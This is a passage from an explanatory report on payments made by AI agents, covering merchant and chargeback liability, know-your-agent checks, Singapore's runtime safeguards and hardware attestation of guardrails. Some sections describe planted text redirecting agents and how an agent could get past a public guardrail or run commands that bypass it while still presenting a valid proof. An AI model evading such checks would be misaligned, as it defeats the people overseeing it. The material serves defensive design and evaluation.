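| Trusted Agent Protocol and Agentic Directory | In live use, optional for merchants |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | In use, with compulsory registration for agents |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce Connect | Pilot |
| AP2 | Published specification, still in development |
| Verifiable Intent | Draft, version 0.1 |
| EMVCo's framework for agentic payments | Draft |

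Governments have done less than the networks. Chargeflow found no law in force that settles who is liable when an agent buys on its own. The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Under Article 26, consumers would choose when they first use an agent whether to confirm every contract it makes, only those that meet set limits, or none. The proposal doesn't specify who pays for a chargeback, though a record of the consumer's choice could be useful evidence.

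### Whether a merchant can refuse an agent

The published rules that Chargeflow describes impose duties on operators and the wallets that support them, but none requires a merchant to give an agent access. Visa also tells merchants that they keep control over how agents access their sites and complete transactions. An airline could therefore decide to serve only agents in Visa's directory. Lawyers at FBT Gibbons also note that a merchant can block a purchase that would be legally valid.

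These rules also don't require merchants to refuse unregistered agents. Operators must register to use the networks' agent programmes, but an unregistered agent can still enter a card number at an ordinary checkout, and a merchant that doesn't check signatures may mistake it for a person. Chargeflow treats such a purchase like any other online card sale.

Fraud controls may stop many agents without anyone deciding to refuse them. An online merchant can use 3-D Secure, a system in which the card issuer checks the buyer during checkout. Lawyers at FBT Gibbons explain that the issuer may examine up to 150 pieces of data, including the buyer's device, location and typing. An agent often connects from a data centre and doesn't type, so the issuer asks for further proof, such as a code sent by text message. If the agent can't receive the code, the purchase fails. Davis Wright Tremaine expected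 merchants to keep using such controls until the industry had an accepted way to prove that a customer authorised an agent.

Card issuers may also limit or forbid the use of their cards in agentic payments, according to Goodwin. The network programmes benefit registered operators by giving both the merchant and the card issuer a reason to allow the purchase.

### Who pays when the customer objects

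Neither major network's public dispute guide has a code for purchases by agents, according to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from a company in the agent business. The outcome depends mainly on what the customer claims and how the agent paid. Chargeflow's account of the likely results comes down to three cases:

| The customer's claim | How the agent paid | Who usually bears the loss |
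|---|---|---|
| "I didn't authorise this" | With a token, through a network's agent programme | The card issuer |
| "I didn't authorise this" | With a card number typed into an ordinary checkout | The merchant, unless the buyer completed 3-D Secure |
| "The agent bought the wrong thing" | Either way | The merchant, unless it can show that the order matched the user's permission and the product listing |

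Signed evidence can help a merchant in all three cases, but it automatically shifts the loss in only some of them. Chargeflow warns that an agent's signature alone doesn't move liability to the card issuer. The payment has to meet the network's conditions for authentication. The networks have already used similar liability shifts for chip cards and 3-D Secure.

Visa's rule on cardholder responsibility should help merchants respond when a customer claims they never authorised a purchase. Its effect is still uncertain because Visa hasn't explained how a card issuer should weigh the rule, and the rule created no new dispute procedure. A cardholder who accepts that the agent placed the order can still complain about the item, price or delivery.

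US law makes a similar distinction. Goodwin explains that a debit payment counts as authorised if the consumer gave an agent their credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. A credit card payment counts as authorised if the agent had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". But credit card customers can also dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. Goodwin expects some customers to claim these grounds when they merely dislike the agent's choice, and says the merchant would bear the loss in practice. Regulators have not yet applied these laws to AI agents.

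The airline in the Cancún example has a reasonable defence if its listing clearly showed the one-hour connection. It can produce the signed checkout document, the customer's authorisation and the order confirmation. If the airline wins, the customer may still have a claim against the operator. Goodwin expects courts to decide such claims case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

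Without signed records, the airline would have very little evidence to answer a dispute. Merchants often respond with the buyer's network address, device details and browsing history, but when an agent makes the purchase, these may describe the operator's server. Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0, a procedure for answering fraud claims, relies on matching such details to the customer's earlier undisputed orders. Chargeflow advises merchants to check whether their agent orders produce usable matches before they depend on the procedure.

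Losing a dispute can cost more than the sale. The networks monitor how many disputes each merchant has and can penalise those with too many. Chargeflow gives a simple calculation with invented figures. If agents place 20% of a merchant's orders and customers dispute 6% of those, while they dispute 0.6% of the rest, the overall rate is:

(0.20 × 6%) + (0.80 × 0.6%) = 1.68%

Visa's standard trigger in the United States and several other regions is a rate of 1.5%. That rate counts fraud reports as well as disputes, and the trigger applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 of these a month. No public source gives the dispute rate for purchases by agents. If it is high, a merchant could have a reason to refuse agents even if each sale is profitable.

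None of the network rules that Chargeflow reviewed makes the operator pay for a chargeback. Under its terms for ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI doesn't decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it. A large merchant may be able to negotiate a contract that makes the operator cover such losses, but Goodwin doubts that small merchants have the leverage.

American Express has gone furthest in covering agents' mistakes. In April 2026 it announced protection for eligible cardholders when a registered agent makes an error, provided that the cardholder approved the agent and the agent sent signed evidence of what the cardholder wanted. In the announcement, American Express didn't say whether it or the merchant would bear the cost. American Express can introduce such a scheme more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it doesn't need thousands of banks to agree.

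The card networks may yet add rules for disputes over agents' purchases. PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reported that Visa was developing dispute and fraud rules for agents, partly because banks feared calls from customers whose agents had misunderstood them. Visa's essay *Agentic payments from the ground up* acknowledges a harder problem, that there is "no settled way to unwind a payment that went wrong" when agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour.

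An agent can also avoid the card system. With x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, it can pay a website in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value. Lawyers at FBT Gibbons note that these payments settle instantly and carry no chargeback rights. A merchant paid this way has less need for evidence that the customer gave permission, because the customer has no standard way to take the money back.

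### A shared record of the user's limits

A signed $200 limit works well for a single ticket, but less well for a budget. Suppose the customer lets the agent spend up to $200 a month on travel. Three merchants could each receive a valid authorisation and accept a $150 order without knowing about the other two orders.

EMVCo's draft framework, published on 1 September 2026, addresses this problem. It concentrates on purchases where the customer's permission has to last, such as subscriptions and purchases under a cumulative budget. EMVCo proposes "Intent Services", a shared system in which payment companies could register what a customer had authorised, look it up and update it before, during and after a purchase. If it worked as intended, the first $150 order would reduce the remaining budget to $50, and a check before the second order would show that there wasn't enough left.

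EMVCo presents Intent Services as an addition to signed records such as Verifiable Intent. The signed record shows what the customer agreed to, and Intent Services adds a shared record of what has happened since. The shared record could also help with cancellation, because a signed permission remains mathematically valid after the customer changes their mind. But it would give whoever runs the service a detailed view of what people plan to buy, so it would matter a great deal who could access the data.

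The framework creates no obligations yet. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* notes that it adds no new requirements for subscription merchants, and Chargeflow found nothing in it about disputes or liability. EMVCo may also develop a standard marker to help card issuers recognise transactions involving agents.

### The operator's own checks

An operator can do more than compare a price with a limit. Goodwin recommends that operators pause to ask the user about unusual merchants or amounts, and that they read a merchant's terms before buying. An operator could also have a rule against booking short connections that involve customs, which would have prevented the purchase in the Cancún example.

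No public description of these card schemes found by early December 2026 includes a way to send the merchant proof that the operator's internal policy checks ran. Visa's rules require operators to enforce the user's limits, and Visa can ask for records or disqualify an operator that fails to enforce them. But an airline that receives an order can't tell from the signature whether the operator ran its checks. AP2's requirement for deterministic code is a sensible instruction to developers, but it has the same weakness, because a valid mandate isn't evidence of what code the operator ran.

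Visa can check a simple spending limit itself, for example by comparing a $184 purchase with a $200 limit. This is more reliable than accepting an operator's proof that it made the same comparison. The customer's limits are in effect a small policy, and the network checks the purchase against them. This works when the customer has expressed a limit as something a computer can test, such as an amount, a date or a list of merchants.

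It works less well when the limit is loose or the agent has misunderstood the request. Pico (2026) argues in *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills* that, by the Verifiable Intent specification's own account, evidence of the cardholder's permission doesn't establish that the agent is trustworthy. Pico is promoting a product to fill that gap, but the distinction between permission and trustworthiness is sound.

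TinyFish suggests that dispute files record what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and why it chose one option over another. Such a record would help explain a bad purchase, but it would not prove that the agent was governed, because an agent can record all its choices without checking any of them against a policy.

The airline can't see whether the agent read planted text before choosing the flight or whether the operator's software checked for such text, and the customer's signature on a $200 limit doesn't show either.

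## Know-your-customer rules and their extension to agents

Banks also deal with people whose intentions they can't see. Know-your-customer (KYC) law sets out what a bank must learn about a customer and what it must do if it can't, and the payment industry has modelled Know Your Agent (KYA) on it. KYC law also covers when one firm may rely on another firm's check and who is responsible if the check was bad, which the schemes for agents mostly leave open.

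### What a bank has to find out

The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose recommendations countries turn into their own laws. Its Recommendation 10 describes customer due diligence, the set of checks at the centre of KYC. A bank must:

- identify the customer and verify the identity from reliable, independent sources;
- find out who ultimately owns or controls a customer that is a company;
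- understand what the customer wants the account for;
- monitor the account while it is open, and check that transactions fit what the bank knows about the customer.

A bank that can't complete these checks must refuse the account or transaction, or end the relationship, and must consider reporting the customer to the authorities.

When a coffee importer in Chicago applies for a bank account, the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires the bank to collect at least the company's name, address and taxpayer number. The bank then verifies these details, perhaps from a business licence or by checking them against a public database. It needs only "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. It must also have a plan for cases where it can't form that belief, covering when to refuse the account, how far the customer may use it while the bank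 is still checking, and when to close it.

Suppose an importer tells its bank that it expects to pay growers in Colombia about $20,000 a month. A $19,000 payment to a Colombian exporter would fit that description, but the same payment to a newly formed company in Cyprus wouldn't. According to the eCFR, US banks must monitor for suspicious transactions and update customer information "on a risk basis", so a bank would review a risky customer more often than a safe one.

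A bank identifies a customer mainly when the account opens and doesn't repeat the process for each payment. The checks are aimed at crime, so the bank has no duty to ask whether an importer is paying too much for its beans. A similar check on an agent could establish who is behind it but reveal very little about whether it makes good decisions.

### Relying on another firm's check

The importer may already have an account at another bank, which has already examined its documents. FATF's Recommendation 17 lets countries allow the second bank to rely on the first bank's work, and the US identification rule has a similar provision. The two set different conditions:

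| | FATF Recommendation 17 | US identification rule |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the other firm can do | Identifying and verifying the customer and its owners, and establishing the purpose of the relationship | Any procedure in the bank's customer identification programme |
| Firms that qualify | Firms under supervision for customer due diligence and record-keeping, taking account of the risks in their country | Financial institutions that have a federal regulator, must run an anti-money-laundering programme, and have their own relationship with the customer |
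| What the bank must get from the firm | The information immediately, and copies of documents on request | A contract requiring the firm to certify each year that it has implemented its programme and will perform the agreed checks |

The US rule also requires the reliance to be "reasonable under the circumstances". A bank that had seen the other firm miss obvious forgeries would have trouble meeting that condition.

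FATF holds the second bank ultimately responsible if the first bank's check was bad. US regulators are more lenient. The US rule itself doesn't mention responsibility, but when the Treasury and the bank regulators explained the final rule, they said they would not hold a bank responsible for the other firm's failure if the bank could show that its reliance was reasonable and that it had the required contract and certifications. A bank that missed any of these conditions would remain solely responsible.

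This difference would matter if lawmakers wrote similar rules for agents. Under FATF's approach, an airline that accepted another company's certificate would still be responsible for a bad agent, so it would want to see the evidence behind the certificate. Under the US approach, the right certificate would protect the airline, so it would have a strong reason to demand one but less reason to check the evidence behind it. Card payments have a similar liability shift, in which a merchant that uses the required safeguard may not have to pay for fraud.

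Both provisions limit who can vouch for a customer. A bank can't satisfy the US rule with a certificate from an ordinary software company, which has no federal financial regulator to punish it for careless checks. Many agent operators are ordinary software companies. If an operator certifies its own agent, the airline has to rely on the word of the party it is trying to assess.

FATF's Recommendation 17 also doesn't let a bank hand over ongoing monitoring. The first bank can confirm that the importer exists and buys coffee, but the second bank must still examine the payments that pass through its own accounts. For agents, this monitoring is arguably the most important part of the checks, because an agent's behaviour can vary much more than a company's name and address.

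### Transfers that arrive without the required information

A payment from abroad resembles an agent's request in that it often starts at an institution with which the receiving bank has no direct relationship. FATF's Recommendation 16, known as the travel rule, requires information about the sender and recipient to travel with the money.

For a cross-border transfer above a threshold of about $1,000, the sender's bank must include the names and account numbers of both parties and another detail about the sender, such as an address. It must check the sender's details and must not send the transfer if any of this information is missing. FATF revised the recommendation in June 2025 to standardise some of these details, and countries have until the end of 2030 to apply the changes.

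The receiving bank must also take reasonable steps to detect transfers with missing information, and have a risk-based procedure for deciding whether to execute, reject or suspend them. If $1,500 arrives from a well-known bank without the sender's address, the receiving bank might pay it out and ask for the address. It might hold $90,000 from a bank that often leaves out the sender's name.

The European Union's version, Regulation 2023/1113, also covers what happens when a payment company repeatedly leaves out required information. The receiving bank may first issue warnings and set deadlines. If the information still doesn't come, the bank must reject the company's future transfers, or restrict or end their relationship. It must also report the company to the authorities.

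An airline could treat agents in much the same way. It might answer a fare search that carries no proof, suspend a refund until the operator supplies proof, and refuse an operator that never does. But the travel rule works because the law binds the banks at both ends of the transfer, and they send the information in common formats. Agent operators have no such duty and no agreed format for the result of a policy check.

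FATF faced a similar difficulty when it extended the travel rule to cryptocurrency companies in 2019. Countries adopted the rule at different times, so a company already bound by it could receive transfers from companies that had no duty to send the required information and sometimes no way to send it. The industry calls this the sunrise issue. A company that refused every transfer lacking the information would have turned away many honest customers.

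A transfer can carry complete information and still be fraudulent. Someone tricked into paying a false invoice will send the money from a real account under their real name. The bank can later use the record to trace the money, much as an airline can use a signed request to trace a bad refund to an operator.

### The framework from Ant International, Mastercard and Visa

The KYA framework that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced in September 2026 has some of the same parts as customer due diligence. Ant International lists three areas of work:

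- Operator traceability would link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business, across networks.
- Shared certification would assess each agent against security and behavioural requirements.
- Continuous monitoring would use identity and transaction signals, and the results would feed into later assessments.

Traceability corresponds to identifying a customer, and monitoring corresponds to watching an account. Certification has no real counterpart in KYC, since banks don't test how customers behave before accepting them. It is also the closest of the three to proof of governance, because it could require an agent to run certain policy checks. But like a listing in Visa's directory, a certificate would cover the agent in general rather than a particular refund.

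The companies say they will "explore opportunities to work towards common principles" among their existing payment protocols. They also plan to develop common approaches in Singapore through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. By early December 2026 they did not appear to have published a joint specification, so it is unclear what the behavioural requirements are, who would test agents against them, and whether an operator would need a new certificate after changing its model.

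It is also unclear how far each network would rely on the others. Ant International's chief innovation officer, Jiang-Ming Yang, told CNBC that an agent registered with Ant wouldn't need to register again with Visa or Mastercard, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. Yet according to the announcement, each network would still do its own verification and make its own decisions. Both could be true if the networks shared the paperwork but judged it separately. For example, Visa might accept Ant's finding that a certain company runs the agent but still refuse the agent's payments because of what Visa has seen on its own network.

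That would resemble Recommendation 17, under which a bank can rely on another firm's identification but has to do its own monitoring. But the announcement contains no equivalent of FATF's rule on responsibility. The companies haven't announced which of them would pay if Ant certified an agent too easily and the agent then caused losses on Visa's network.

### Singapore's checks before an action

MAS has come closer to addressing whether a particular action passed a policy check. On 3 July 2026 it published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which it wrote with eight companies. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists them as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

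SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes SAFR's four components. To see roughly how they would work, suppose the coffee importer's bank ran an agent to pay customers' invoices, and the agent proposed to send $19,000 to the new company in Cyprus.

1. The proposal goes into a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence.
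2. The identity component compares the agent with its entry in a register. An agent that doesn't match gets no further.
3. The controls repository supplies the rules that apply. They can come from regulation, the bank's own policies, the terms of a product or the customer's instructions. Here one rule might be that a person must confirm any first payment above $10,000 to a new recipient.
4. The disposition engine tests the proposal against the rules and chooses one of four outcomes: execute it, let it proceed but flag it for monitoring, pause it for a person to review, or deny it. This payment would go to a person.
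5. The audit log records the proposal, the rules and the outcome. Nobody can delete an entry, and any tampering leaves evidence.

A bank can build this in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. The agent itself can produce the record before each action, or a gateway placed in front of existing agents can intercept the calls they make to other systems. The gateway is probably easier to add to an existing agent, and the agent can't skip it as long as every call has to pass through it. But a gateway captures mainly the outgoing call, so it may record less about why the agent made it.

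Participants have applied the framework to payments, treasury operations, wealth management and drafting material for clients. In most of these cases, a financial institution governs agents that it runs or admits to its own systems. The institution writes the rules, operates the checkpoint and keeps the log, so it can trust the result without cryptographic proof from outside.

An airline that received a request from such an agent wouldn't automatically see any of this. For SAFR to provide proof of governance, the institution would have to send the outcome with the request in a form the airline could verify, perhaps as a signed decision receipt. The airline would also need to know which rules were in the institution's repository, since a checkpoint with lenient rules would produce records that look just as good.

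SAFR isn't binding. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it doesn't anticipate future guidance. Singapore banks will still have to take account of MAS's broader guidelines on AI risk, which MAS told parliament on 5 August would cover agents. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS put those guidelines out for consultation in November 2025 and is taking "a principles-based approach". The guidelines may therefore let banks choose their own technical controls.

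Regulators elsewhere have mostly been less specific. PYMNTS contrasts SAFR with the European supervisory authorities' general call for "enhanced governance" of frontier AI models, and with Hong Kong's voluntary frameworks. Nikhil Rathi, who heads the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, said in June that legislation "will never keep up" with AI, and favoured letting the regulator use more judgment.

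### A protocol for customers' own agents

SAFR leaves banks with the harder case of a customer who brings an agent that the bank didn't build. On 19 November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced that MAS would facilitate a KYA protocol for such agents. *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026) reports that the protocol is meant to help financial institutions determine an agent's identity, authority and mandate before deciding which transactions to allow.

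Chia acknowledged that many institutions have no terms or channels for agents yet, so some customers give agents their own login details. He advised against this because there is "insufficient assurance of safety". A bank also can't tell an agent using a customer's login from the customer, so it can't apply a lower spending limit to the agent or ask who operates it.

The planned protocol would give the bank a reason to open a separate channel. Once the bank knew that an agent was acting under a $5,000 mandate, it could let the agent pay small invoices but block larger payments, while the importer's human staff kept their usual limits. The day before Chia's speech, MAS named safe agentic transactions as one of three national AI missions for finance (Gan, 2026, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*). That suggests serious political support, but MAS has so far announced only the development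 of a protocol and no duty to use it. Proof of an agent's identity, authority and mandate also would not show whether the agent's own policy checks ran.

### How far an agent resembles a customer

KYC relies on the customer that the bank identified in March still being the customer in October. An importer might change its address or owners, but it remains the same legal person, with a taxpayer number, a history and assets that a court can reach. An AI agent has no taxpayer number, history or assets in its own right.

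US law already covers accounts for things that aren't legal persons. When someone opens an account for a civic club without legal status, the customer is the individual who opens it, according to the definition BankersOnline reproduces. By the same logic, a bank could treat the user or operator behind an agent as the customer. This would establish legal identity fairly well, but it wouldn't help the bank predict what the agent will do, because a reliable company that runs a good agent today could still run a bad one later.

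An operator can replace the model behind an agent overnight, change the agent's instructions, connect it to new tools, or start ten thousand copies under one registration. A certificate based on tests of one version is weak evidence about the next. Operators could record each version and seek a new certificate after every change, but frequent updates would make that expensive, and a security fix might be delayed until testing finished. The annual certification in the US reliance rule suits a bank's compliance department much better than software that can change this quickly.

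Strict control over versions wouldn't remove the problem either, because planted text can redirect an agent while its model, code and certificate stay the same. Another customer's agent running the same version may behave well.

The same version of an agent can also respond differently to the same prompt. In *'Know your agent'*, Gordon (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund note from April that contrasts this variability with payment systems, which rely on predictable rules and clear accountability. A test can therefore only estimate how often an agent goes wrong. If a certified agent made a serious error once in 10,000 requests and sent 50,000 requests a day, it would make about five serious errors a day even if its certificate were perfectly accurate.

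Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, said that "you need to know your agents much more than you know your customers". Her company sells technology to financial firms and stands to gain if they agree. Benson Wong, head of digital at JPMorgan Private Bank, told the same reporter that he had never seen an agent's technology cause a bad outcome, and that the problems came from processes, compliance and controls. His experience is a reason to examine how an operator runs its agent as well as the model itself, though agents inside a private bank probably encounter far less hostile text than agents on the open web.

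The contrast with human customers is also easy to exaggerate. People get hacked, fall for scams and sell access to their accounts to money launderers, and a company can pass from careful owners to criminals. KYC law requires monitoring as well as verification because a verified customer may not stay honest.

### Monitoring and a responsible operator

Monitoring can catch some of what certification misses, because it depends on what the agent does rather than on which version is running. If an agent that usually pays Colombian exporters starts paying companies in Cyprus, the bank can react without knowing whether the cause was an update, a thief or a planted instruction. The three companies' plan to feed monitoring results into certification is therefore sensible, since an agent could lose its certificate after a week of suspicious activity instead of keeping it until the next annual review.

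Banks would need to adjust their monitoring first, because fraud controls designed around people can also stop legitimate agents. Daly quotes Lev Brodsky, of the payment company FinteqHub, who expects fraud systems to decline fewer good payments if KYA is built into them.

Monitoring also often comes too late to protect the first victim. If an agent sends a request every ten seconds and the bank takes an hour to notice that it has been redirected, the agent will have sent 360 requests by then. Monitoring works best where the damage can be reversed, as with many card payments, and where the agent has a long enough record to show what is normal. It does little to help an airline decide whether to grant a $640 refund when the request is the first it has received from a new operator.

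Making the operator responsible for its agent helps in some of the remaining cases. If the operator has to pay for whatever its agent does, the airline has less reason to care which model was running, and the operator has a reason to test updates and limit what the agent can do. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information took a similar but more general position in a reply to parliament, saying that organisations deploying AI should ensure meaningful human accountability, with controls that match the system's risks and level of autonomy.

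Whether this works depends on who the responsible party is. The three-company framework would trace an agent to an operator, a cardholder or a business. If that party is the cardholder, it may be a customer who has never seen the agent's code and can't fix it. If it is a small company with no assets, the airline can identify the company but has no realistic way to recover its money. Asking operators for insurance or a deposit would help with recovery, but it would also make it harder for small operators to take part.

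A pilot at J.P. Morgan shows how a bank that already knows its customer can also check each request from the customer's agent. Daly describes a test in which an agent for Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, managed the euro balance in an account with Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. Hyundai Card signed a mandate in advance. When its agent asked for a currency trade, Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority and compared the request with the mandate. Kinexys's own AI agent could then execute the trade, pass it to a person or refuse it.

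Kinexys checked the request itself, so it didn't have to rely on Hyundai Card's word. An update to Hyundai Card's agent wouldn't have weakened that check, and a redirected agent could only have asked for trades within the mandate. This is stronger protection than a certificate, but it requires an existing account, a mandate agreed beforehand and a kind of request that is easy to compare with the mandate. An airline would rarely have these with a stranger. So far the test has covered one agent dealing with one other agent, and Kinexys plans to try one-to-many dealings in later phases.

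## Hardware attestation that a named check was run

Kinexys could check Hyundai Card's request itself, but an airline can't check facts that only the operator of a stranger's agent has. If the operator checks them, the airline has to trust the operator's report. Remote attestation adds signed evidence from the operator's hardware about which program ran.

Suppose the operator uses a small program, with public source code, that releases a refund request only if the customer confirmed the new card within the past ten minutes. The airline wants evidence that this program, and not an altered copy, released the $640 request.

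### From a measurement to a decision

The general procedure, which Birkholz and colleagues describe for any kind of hardware, has four steps:

1. When the program loads, a protected part of the operator's machine computes a hash of it, called a measurement. Changing one line of the program changes the measurement.
2. The machine signs the measurement with a private key that the operator shouldn't be able to extract.
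3. A verifier tests the signature, using a certificate from the hardware's manufacturer, and compares the measurement with a reference value, the known hash of the approved program.
4. The airline applies its own policy to the verifier's result and decides whether to pay the refund.

A program that measured itself could report any hash, so a lower-level component has to measure it. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device that starts in stages. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, and the bootloader then measures the core of the operating system before running it. Nothing measures the lowest component, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it.

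The main experiment in this field used Nitro Enclaves, a form of TEE from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. An enclave has six measurements, including one for the whole software image, one for the operating system's core and one for the application. A verifier can therefore detect a change to the operating system even if the application is the same.

The reference value is easy to get when the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, because the airline can compile it and compute the hash itself. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that when the program is private, the verifier has to accept the developer's reference value and learns only that a program with that hash is running, not what the program does.

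The airline can get the verifier's result in two ways. In the "passport model", the operator's machine sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to any airline that asks. In the "background-check model", the machine sends its evidence to the airline, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. The passport model is simpler for the airline, which can read one format and trust one verifier's key whatever hardware the operator uses. But a result that the operator can show to several airlines describes the state of its machine and doesn't cover any particular refund.

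### Tying the evidence to one refund

An operator could run the approved program on Monday, save the signed report, replace the program on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's report. The signature would still be valid, so the airline needs a way to tell when the machine made the report.

The report could include a signed time, but in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area, so the TEE can't rely on it. A separate party could instead send out a new identifier at intervals for machines to include in their reports. The most direct method is a nonce, which is an unpredictable random number. The airline sends the nonce and accepts only a report that contains it, which shows that the machine signed the report after the airline sent the number.

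Birkholz and colleagues warn that a machine may sign a report long after collecting the measurements in it, so even a newly signed report could be out of date unless the signer makes sure its values are still current. The software could also change just after signing. A nonce therefore reduces the risk of relying on an outdated report but doesn't eliminate it.

A fresh report also doesn't prove that the refund request was checked. The operator could run the approved program on one machine, use it to answer the airline's nonce, and send the refund request from another machine that ran no check. To prevent this, the approved program itself has to put a hash of the exact request into the signed report, and only after the request passes. The airline can then hash the request it received and compare the two hashes.

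Nitro's reports can carry both values, because the format includes optional fields for a nonce and for other data that the application chooses, according to AWS. A report can also be genuine without either value. The certificate that accompanies a report expires three hours after it is issued, AWS explains, so an airline that relied only on that expiry time could accept a report made well before the refund request.

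### A guardrail around a private agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, by researchers at the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, is the most direct test of this approach with working agents. It addresses the problem that someone chatting with a remote agent can't tell whether the developer runs the advertised guardrail. The developer could publish the whole agent, but its instructions may be a trade secret.

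Their solution is a public wrapper program, f, that contains a public guardrail. The TEE loads and measures f, and only then does the developer add the private agent. The wrapper passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail. For an input x and a response r, it then obtains a signed document containing the measurement of f and the value

d = Hash(x, r)

The user checks that the signature leads back to AWS, that the measurement matches the published code, and that d matches the message they sent and the response they received. The developer can't substitute the hash of another response, because the code that computes d is part of f, and changing it would change the measurement. The user never sees the agent's instructions.

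The researchers built this with OpenClaw agents on Nitro Enclaves, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. They tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, an AI model from Meta, classified messages as safe or unsafe, and an open-source tool called Loki checked claims by searching the web.

They then tampered with a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100 and the agent's response in another 100. Verification caught every change. This is good evidence that the software compares hashes and signatures correctly, but the researchers didn't try to break the TEE or get bad content past the guardrail.

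Running inside the enclave made the agents slower:

| Task | In the enclave | Outside it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 29.7% |
| Response to a chat message | 2.83 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 20.41 seconds | 15.96 seconds | 27.8% |
| Response to a factual question | 2.41 seconds | 1.93 seconds | 24.8% |

The researchers report an average increase of 34%, though a simple average of these four rows is about 30%. Creating each proof took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. If airlines adopted the same method, nearly all the delay would therefore fall on the operator, apart from the time needed to exchange a nonce.

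The operator would also pay more for its server. The enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, or about $138 over a 30-day month. An ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw costs $0.0104 an hour, or about $7.50 a month. The researchers attribute most of the difference to memory, because the enclave must hold the guardrail's entire software environment, including an operating system. An operator that already rents large machines might see a much smaller increase, but the cost could deter a hobbyist who runs one agent.

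### What the measurement doesn't cover

The wrapper called GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard through outside services instead of running them inside the enclave, so the proof covers the code that sent each message and acted on the reply, but not the model that produced the reply. If the outside service had swapped Llama Guard for a cheaper model, the measurement would have stayed the same. The wrapper can check the service's certificate to confirm that it reached the right company, but the researchers leave it to whoever checks the proof to decide whether to trust the service.

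The developer's agent is also unmeasured, by design, and it runs in the same enclave as the guardrail. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run arbitrary commands there, the agent might bypass the guardrail while the measurement still looked right. The researchers suggest accepting only text instructions from the developer, not executable code. That would reduce the risk but also rule out agents with custom software.

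The researchers demonstrated a looser version of the proof on the messaging service Telegram. A user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent advised against it and supplied an attestation. The signed hash covers the response but not the user's question, so the user can confirm that the advice went through the guardrail, but not which question the agent was answering. An equivalent proof for a refund would show that somebody approved "yes, go ahead" but not what they were approving.

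Users must also trust AWS, since its software takes the measurements and signs the reports. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using TEEs when AI helps to assess grant applications. It similarly says that the evidence from any attestation is only as strong as the TEE, the manufacturer's attestation service and the list of approved measurements, which has to be up to date. Researchers have published attacks that break some TEEs, and the risk is greater when the operator has physical access to the machine.

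### A check that ran and an action that is safe

The guardrail in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, was often wrong. On ToxicChat, a public set of chat messages, 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe (its precision), and it caught 54% of the unsafe messages (its recall). At that recall, about 460 of every 1,000 unsafe messages would pass, each with a valid proof.

The guardrail did better on safe messages, with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.89. That recall means it still wrongly flagged about one safe message in nine. An airline that required such a guardrail would turn away some honest customers and let many bad requests through. These figures are for chat messages, so they don't predict how well any guardrail would judge refund requests.

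Loki's mistakes were more evenly spread. It caught 81% of the false statements, but only 74% of the statements it accepted were true.

Because the guardrail's code has to be public for users to compute its measurement, a dishonest developer can study the code and build an agent that gets past the guardrail. The researchers give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof while misleading its users. They say nobody should interpret or advertise a proof of guardrail as proof of safety.

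Their remedy is for users to ask for proofs only from guardrails that count as best practice. Researchers would decide which guardrails qualify by testing them on shared benchmarks and trying to break them. This is sensible, but it means that cryptography alone is not enough, because someone still has to decide which measurements to trust and change that decision when a guardrail turns out to be weak.

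The ten-minute rule for refunds avoids some of these problems. Comparing two times doesn't need an AI model, so the whole check could run inside the measured program, and planted text couldn't change the result. But the program still needs the time when the customer confirmed the card. If that time comes from the operator's unmeasured software, the operator can supply a false one and still get a genuine proof. If the customer signs the confirmation with a passkey, the measured program can verify the signature itself, which makes the proof much stronger.

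Even then, the refund could be fraudulent. A thief who has taken over the customer's phone could confirm the card, and the program would correctly find that someone had confirmed it within ten minutes. The airline would lose $640 even though the proof accurately showed that the request met the rule.

### From responses to requests

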